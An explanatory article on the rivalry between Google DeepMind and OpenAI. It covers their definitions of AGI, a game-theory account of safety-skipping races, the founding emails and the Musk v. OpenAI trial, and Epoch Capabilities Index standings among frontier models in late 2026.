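# Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the race to artificial general intelligence: how competition shapes research and safety

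## The two companies, the goal of AGI and what is meant by a race

Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) research unit and makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Observers often describe them as rivals in a race to build it. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers have since joined the race and also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

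The main dates are these:

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2014:** Google, which has had an AI team of its own called Google Brain since 2011, buys DeepMind.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly as a counterweight to Google.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google Brain invent the Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models.
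- **2019:** OpenAI sets up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind.

### Who owns and runs them

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, has run the unit since August 2026. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

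OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, has a more unusual structure, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shareholdings at the time of the restructuring as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation controls the business through special voting rights rather than its minority stake. It appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time, although most of the Foundation's own directors sit on both boards. The shareholdings have since changed, and Amazon held roughly 5% by the end of July 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insider Monkey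 in *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

The difference in ownership matters for a race because both companies need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Google can pay for it from the profits of its established business. OpenAI relies heavily on outside investors, so it has to persuade them that it will not fall behind. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledged that buying so much compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird" from outside, and explained it by a belief in future prosperity.

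### Two definitions of AGI

The term AGI is older than either company. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, came up with the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. People still disagree about what the term covers, and the two companies have published different definitions.

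OpenAI's Charter, adopted in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system has to work largely by itself and do better than people at most paid work.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They grade performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, separately from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The grid shown here combines the two and includes some of their examples.

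| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly limited set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
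| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; such a system would be a superintelligence |

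The placements date from 2023, and the frontier models of December 2026 are far more capable than the ones in the right-hand column. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few.

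*Levels of AGI* has a separate scale for autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow.

A system can count as AGI under one company's definition but not the other's. Suppose a model drafts contracts, analyses data, writes software and learns unfamiliar tasks, and outperforms 60% of the adults who have the relevant skill on most cognitive tasks. It works only on request, and a person approves each step. On the Google DeepMind scale, it is a Level 2 system, or "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits many earlier definitions, including Legg's. It is not AGI by the Charter's definition because it is not highly autonomous.

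Now suppose its maker stops requiring approvals and lets it work alone for weeks. It stays at Level 2 because its skill has not changed. It now meets the Charter's definition if "outperform humans" means doing better than the typical worker, but falls far short if it means doing better than nearly everyone in the trade. Morris and colleagues lean towards the stricter reading and match OpenAI's threshold to Level 4. On that reading, Google DeepMind could announce a Competent AGI while OpenAI considered the same system two levels below its own threshold.

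Morris and colleagues credit OpenAI's definition with measuring what a system can do, whatever the mechanism inside it. They object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value. They also point out that a system produces economic value only once it is deployed, and laws or ethical objections may keep a capable system out of use. It is unclear whether "work" includes manual work, but they infer that OpenAI did not mean it to, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

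Their 2023 scale comes with no test, and they chose not to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, so two careful assessors could put the same model on different levels. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five degrees to replace the split between narrow and general. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since outlined a way to test systems. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system with a sample of people on each. The sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is an easier standard for many specialised tasks than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale.

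All this work compares machines with people, but neither company's definition requires a machine to think the way people do. A system could reach any level by methods that have nothing in common with a brain's.

### When a contest is a race

Two companies with the same goal are in a race if each gains by reaching it before the other, so that each one's speed depends on the other's. Economists speak of a first-mover advantage when arriving early brings a lasting benefit, for instance because customers do not switch. With AGI the advantage could be unusually large, since a system able to do AI research might help build its own successor and so widen its developer's lead. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a substantial military advantage. The size of the first-mover advantage remains uncertain, and the history of the two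 companies gives some reason to doubt that it is large. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, but five years later OpenAI used it to launch ChatGPT, the product that made chatbots popular.

For a race to threaten safety, safety work must also take time. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, fix what they find and test again, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime. If the tests took only an afternoon, or if releasing later had no disadvantage, speed and safety would not conflict.

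An everyday case has the same structure. Two pizzerias on one street deliver by scooter, and customers order from whichever is quicker. One owner tells the riders to stop waiting at amber lights, and wins customers until the other owner does the same. Orders then divide as they did before, but both sets of riders take more risks. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor takes less care because the other has done so or might. The riders also endanger pedestrians, who have no part in the sale. Unless a court or an insurer makes the pizzerias pay for that harm, the owners can ignore it. Economists call harm of this kind an externality. Traffic police could solve much of the problem by stopping both firms' riders, and neither owner would lose customers.

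The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could work between two AI developers, A and B. They would finish at the same time, but either can finish three months earlier by skipping safety tests. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning it. If the winning system is untested, it has a 10% chance of causing an accident, which would mean a loss of 60 for each developer and 600 for the rest of the world. The table gives the average result for A, then for B.

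| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | −6, 94 |
| **A skips** | 94, −6 | 44, 44 |

A gains by skipping testing, whatever B does. It gets 94 instead of 50 if B tests, and 44 instead of −6 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 44 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had tested. Neither developer takes into account the externality, an average loss of 60 to the rest of the world.

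The result depends heavily on the prize. Suppose the developer who finishes first gets 55 and the other gets 45. Skipping alone now brings A only 49, so two developers who trusted each other would both test. But if A expected B to skip, A would still do better by skipping too, getting 44 instead of 39. Suspicion is then enough to start the race to the bottom, even though neither side wants it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue more generally that racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing, and that attempts at joint action can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem.

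Competition can also improve safety. If customers preferred the pizzeria with the better accident record, each owner would have a reason to be more careful than the other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the equivalent among AI developers a race to the top, in which good safety practice spreads from one company to the rest.

OpenAI's Charter expressed an early concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a "competitive race" without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is hard to apply without agreement on what counts as success, which has become no easier to reach. Altman said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's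 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". His 2026 principles keep the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but they don't define AGI or repeat the Charter's promise. Instead, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

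Companies can race to build AGI without agreeing on what would count as reaching it, because some of the rewards come earlier. Each new frontier model can bring customers, investment and staff, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The rivalry may therefore work more like a long series of short races than a single race to a known endpoint.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

Accounts of the rivalry usually conflate three questions: whether Google DeepMind and OpenAI lead the race, how much the race determines what they research, and whether it makes the technology less safe.

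Researchers can largely determine which company leads by giving released models the same tests and comparing the scores. However, a company may hold back its best model, and higher scores do not necessarily mean that it is closer to AGI. Researchers can also learn little from scores about why a developer is hurrying. It might hurry even without rivals, because it expects AGI to cure diseases or because demand is strong.

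The race's effect on research cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe what each company would have done without the other. Founding documents and court records show the reasons people gave at the time, while publications and budgets show where the effort went. The most useful evidence comes from clearly dated decisions in which a company changed course soon after a rival's move, though it might have made the change anyway.

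Safety is even harder to measure, because the disaster people fear most has not happened. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when racing would raise the danger, but the models rely on assumptions about prizes and risks that may not hold for real companies. Researchers also run experiments to see how people behave in a simplified race, usually for small sums of money. Company leaders and staff know the pressure at first hand, but many also have products to sell or a career to protect.

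## What founding documents and court records show about how the rivalry began

Most of what outsiders know about the rivalry's early years comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, and the two sides released dozens of private emails and parts of the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. DeepMind has never had to open its files in this way, so accounts of its side rely on leaks, interviews and two books: *Supremacy* (2024), by the journalist Parmy Olson, and *The Infinity Machine* (2026), by Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby talked to Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. His book is therefore a better guide to how Hassabis remembers events than to what Google's managers were thinking.

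### DeepMind's plan and its sale to Google

Hassabis announced his goal early. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) describes him hesitating on stage near San Francisco in August 2010 before telling the audience that he meant to talk about building AGI. DeepMind's founders summed up their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. When an interviewer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reminded Hassabis of the plan, he replied that the broad outline had gone "unbelievably well".

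DeepMind's pitch didn't mention rivals, since very few people were openly trying to build AGI in 2010. But it implied that if solving intelligence opens the way to everything else, whoever does it first will have a head start in medicine, energy and every other field. An investor who believed this had a reason to back DeepMind, and also a reason to worry about who would own it.

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and invested in DeepMind. When Google moved to buy the company, he tried to arrange other financing to prevent the sale, but Google completed the purchase in January 2014. Newspapers reported the price as about £400 million.

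DeepMind's founders obtained unusual terms from Google, which agreed not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up a board to oversee its ethics and safety. Hodson reported that the companies also signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which would give an ethics board control of any AGI technology DeepMind created. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check who would choose the board's members or decide whether a system counted as AGI. No court has ruled on whether Google would have to obey it.

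### The safety board and the founding of OpenAI

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company near Los Angeles. The fullest account is a New York Times reconstruction from December 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would turn against Google, and that the company would have to share its wealth with them. Musk agreed. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, thought the worries were overblown, and Larry Page, who then ran Google, argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The meeting ended without agreement. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, later told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk left convinced that Google would accept no limit on its power.

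The board seems never to have met again. In 2021 a former DeepMind employee told the Wall Street Journal that the promised ethics board had never convened. The employee either had not heard of the SpaceX meeting or did not consider one argument among executives and investors to be the oversight DeepMind had promised.

OpenAI announced its existence four months later, on 11 December 2015. Its backers included two people who had attended the SpaceX meeting, Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The emails show that the plan for OpenAI predated that failed meeting. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed. If so, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the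 world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. By 24 June Altman had drafted a mission and proposed a governing group of five people, including himself and Musk, and Musk had agreed. Musk was therefore already planning a competitor to DeepMind when he hosted its safety board in August, though the meeting may have strengthened his resolve.

Musk's fear of AI also came before OpenAI. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes his warnings in television interviews and on social media that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk often traces his break with Google to a quarrel at one of his birthday parties, where Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring human beings over machines. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, while the New York Times dates it to the summer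 of 2015, when Musk and Altman were already making plans. The date affects whether the quarrel could have prompted those plans, and dated emails are better evidence on such questions than memories.

Altman's motive is harder to judge. He was writing to Elon Musk, who had publicly called AI a danger and had just failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Naming Google as the threat was an effective way to ask Musk for money, though Altman could easily have believed it himself.

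The two organisations began to compete at once, mainly for researchers. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, because the smaller figure would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's new recruits, and asked Musk to approve higher pay for all of them. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped" by DeepMind unless it hired the best people, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These messages are good evidence of a race in the strict sense, because OpenAI's founders based decisions on funding and pay directly on what they expected DeepMind to do. No comparable set of DeepMind emails is public, so it is unclear how seriously Hassabis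 took OpenAI.

### Money, compute and the fear of one person in control

OpenAI's leaders say they realised in early 2017 that the compute needed for AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. Donations were far smaller. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a small part of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced.

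In the second half of 2017, the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to him that these terms would give him a path to absolute control of AGI. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to the nonprofit.

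A few months later Musk proposed another solution, attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He forwarded an analysis concluding that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and added that Tesla offered the only hope of matching Google. The others declined, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0% unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

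OpenAI published the emails about Tesla and the 0% estimate itself, and it chose ones that helped its case. They are still strong evidence that Musk told OpenAI's leaders, with no lawsuit in view, that it could not keep up with Google on the money it had. He later argued in court that leaving the nonprofit form was a betrayal. The emails do not show that OpenAI needed the particular structure it chose, that its leaders needed to own so much of it, or that Musk approved. He could consistently believe that OpenAI needed billions and that nobody should get rich from a charity he had paid for.

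Brockman's journal entries make it hard to believe that compute was the only motive, though they do not show that the need for compute was invented. In 2017 he asked himself what would bring him to $1 billion, and he wrote that taking the nonprofit away from Musk would be wrong. OPB reported that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. A journal is more likely to be candid than an email to a donor, because its writer has nobody to persuade. But Musk's lawyers picked out the passages that hurt Brockman most, and people write down passing thoughts that they never act on.

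Throughout this correspondence, the founders feared that one person might control AGI, and each mainly feared that it would be somebody else. Musk and Altman feared Google, and Brockman and Sutskever came to fear Musk. In April 2026, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that no one has the ring. This fear can justify racing as easily as restraint, because anyone who believes that the leading developer can't be trusted with AGI, and that nobody can stop it from being built, has a reason to build it first.

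### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss it, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported, and a trial began in Oakland, California, at the end of April. Two claims against OpenAI went to the jury: breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

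On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust.

The jurors decided only the question of timing, not the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish why OpenAI changed its form or whether its leaders deceived Musk. The jurors also did not consider OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which argued that Musk had no right to complain because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

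OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, as The Decoder reported. They also called Musk's lawsuit a tactic to slow down a rival, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked the jurors why Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit. That is a fair question about his motives in 2023, when he founded xAI, but his views could have changed in the eight years after OpenAI's founding.

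A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) concluded that the first two weeks of testimony had produced no single decisive document. The judge said the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, and Eddy answered that all the documents supported Altman and none supported Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That is an advocate's summary, and the emails support Altman on the need for money but Musk on how much he and the others had once said about keeping AGI out of private hands.

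After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a July 2026 appeal to the Ninth Circuit in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

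Musk's antitrust claims, that OpenAI had competed unfairly, were still unresolved when the trial ended and could be heard in a second phase, but the trial may have weakened them. According to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, the jury heard so much testimony about fierce competition in AI that it will be harder to argue that OpenAI has suppressed it.

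### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI adopted its Charter two months after Musk left the board. In it, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise is meant to reduce the pressure on whichever developer leads, which has time to finish its safety tests if the developer in second place has agreed to stop and help.

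For this to work, the leading project has to believe OpenAI's promise, and the Charter gives it little reason to. It doesn't say who would judge whether a project is careful enough, or close enough to AGI, to qualify. OpenAI said only that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". In practice, this leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders and board, and the rival would also have to accept the help.

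The usual trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is also hard to act on. If Google DeepMind's managers privately put their chance at 60%, OpenAI could not see that estimate. If OpenAI's managers put their own chance at 65%, they could reasonably decide that Google DeepMind was not ahead and carry on. Public estimates would not settle the matter, because each company has a reason to sound confident to investors. Two large companies that agreed to stop competing might well break antitrust law.

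There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. The most similar event was in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the board and Anthropic discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the idea, and the talks failed within days. By his account, they arose from a crisis over who should lead OpenAI, not from a judgement that Anthropic was close to AGI.

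It is less clear whether OpenAI has dropped the promise. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented it as one of three arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The others were control by the nonprofit, which remains, and a cap on investors' returns, which ended with the restructuring of October 2025. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026 with the promise intact, so Euronews went slightly too far when it concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project because Altman's principles of April 2026 left the promise out. But in June OpenAI (2026) also wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work, and it listed nothing like the promise among them. Altman said in the principles that he would be open about when, how and why they change, but he did not explain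 what had become of the promise. A rival deciding today whether it could safely slow down would be unwise to count on it.

### DeepMind's attempts to win independence from Google

While OpenAI was moving towards private investors, DeepMind's founders, in the years after the SpaceX meeting, were negotiating for a legal structure that would stop Google from controlling AGI alone. Olson told most of this story, first in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and then in *Supremacy*. Mallaby later covered it in *The Infinity Machine* and in an extract in the magazine Colossus.

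In 2017, at a staff retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". The phrase has no legal meaning, and in later talks they asked to become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. Under the proposal, Alphabet would have continued to fund DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that Alphabet did not use it for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind also wanted a review board that included outsiders, and Barack Obama was on a shortlist of people to approach. In 2019 it registered new companies in preparation for a separation.

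Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021, and DeepMind stayed inside the company. A council of senior Google and DeepMind executives would oversee its work, without the outsiders the founders had wanted since 2014.

Google has never publicly explained its refusal, but DeepMind's accounts suggest that Google did not want to give up control of a company it was funding so heavily. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million and Google wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because no other source of money and compute on that scale was readily available. OpenAI was in much the same position when it turned to Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) observed that the wider issue behind the Musk trial was whether the leading AI developers can become independent competitors or will go on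 depending on the technology giants.

How badly Hassabis wanted to leave Google is open to interpretation. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby said that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal. He also described what he called the classic criticism of Hassabis, that he is so "consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Hassabis might have wanted independence to keep AGI safe from Google, or to make sure he would be the one to deliver it. It is hard to separate these motives using his own recollections, recorded after he had spent more than a decade at Google.

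Google turned DeepMind down in the spring of 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it cannot have been reacting to ChatGPT's success.

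## What measurements show about who leads

When Musk and Altman planned OpenAI in 2015, Google was the competitor they worried about. Eleven years later, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, holds the highest score on the broadest public index of AI ability. OpenAI's best score is roughly equal, and Google's is somewhat lower. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are still among the three leading developers, but they are no longer the top two.

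### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, because it can't separate the best models once they get nearly everything right. Models have also often been tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

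Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains a model's score on a benchmark with three numbers. C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

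A program finds the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores collected so far. A benchmark is therefore rated as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do poorly on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the approach. Epoch then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

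The formula also helps to explain why the best models are hard to rank. It predicts that a model with an ECI score of 169 will get 99.3% on ARC-AGI and one with 174 will get 99.8%. On WeirdML, it predicts 87% and 91%. Older benchmarks therefore barely separate today's leading models, whose order depends on a few very hard tests. Epoch lists a model only if it has scored between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks.

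Scores can also change after publication, because the program recalculates all of them when new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model's ECI score as 166 when OpenAI released it in September 2026. By late October it was 169. A difference of one or two points between rivals is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. It sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so their scores may understate how far they are behind the frontier.

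A single scale also can't show whether a model has overtaken people. Most people get nearly full marks on visual puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* points out that one index cannot rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. The ECI can rank Anthropic against OpenAI, but a record score on it does not mean a model has reached AGI.

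### The standings in late 2026

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October 2026, each with a score of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch scored it 174, a new record. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

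Epoch found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would take a little over four months to rise from 169 to 174, the 5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

Each developer improves in jumps, when it releases a model, rather than by a steady 14 points a year. A single jump can be larger than the whole gap. Google's best score rose from 157 in early September, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 166 with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to selected partners on 30 September. That nine-point jump equals almost eight months of the usual trend. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, so part of the jump came from comparing a small model with a large one.

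OpenAI responded even faster to Fable 5.2, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. It cannot have built the model in that time, so Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Much of the apparent four-month lead was therefore a difference in release dates.

A four-month lead may still matter to users. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship still holds, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about twice as long. The benefit is confined to hard work, though. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, which had scored 5 points lower in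 October.

Chinese open-weight models are further behind. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October, against 171 for the leaders. Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, whose comparison Mantell and Stewart reported, found that the best closed models had similar scores in March and April, six to seven months earlier. Dividing the 11-point gap by the general trend of 14 points a year would suggest a lag of about nine months, but that method is less reliable here because cybersecurity scores have been rising faster.

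### Google's return

In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini was finished, that it no longer considered DeepMind a frontier lab, and that the lab's chances of matching the best models again had fallen to zero. Gemini researchers pinned the report to their desks.

By the end of November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's new head, told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times that leading in AI was the company's top priority and that he was 100% sure Google would set the standard at the frontier. Morris himself described Google as having regained its place in the race. The newspaper Al Bayan ran the interview in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026).

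Artificial Analysis runs another index that combines several tests, and its results largely support the claim that Google is back among the leaders. On 30 September, the company placed Gemini 4 Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 and described Google as one of the top three labs again (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous large model had scored 30. On 28 October, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place outright with 59 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

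The lead lasted three weeks at most. By 18 November, Google's newest model was third with a score of 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu can fairly say that Google is competing at the front again, but it was not in first place at the time of his interview.

Google's third place may understate its position, because it sells Neon as a mid-range model. On coding tasks, Neon scored 59 at an average cost of $6.86 per task, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. A customer paying for thousands of these tasks might reasonably regard Google as the leader.

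Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some of the research that produces more capable AI systems. He said Google would not give up human oversight entirely. If recursive self-improvement strongly favoured whoever was ahead, the leader's scores should pull away from everyone else's. But in November 2026 two companies were roughly level at the top, and a third had just caught up from far behind. All three may be getting a similar benefit, or the effect may still be small. The effect could also be larger in unreleased models.

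### Where the rankings disagree

Which model leads depends on what the tests cover. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee found that it led in mathematics with a record score of 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

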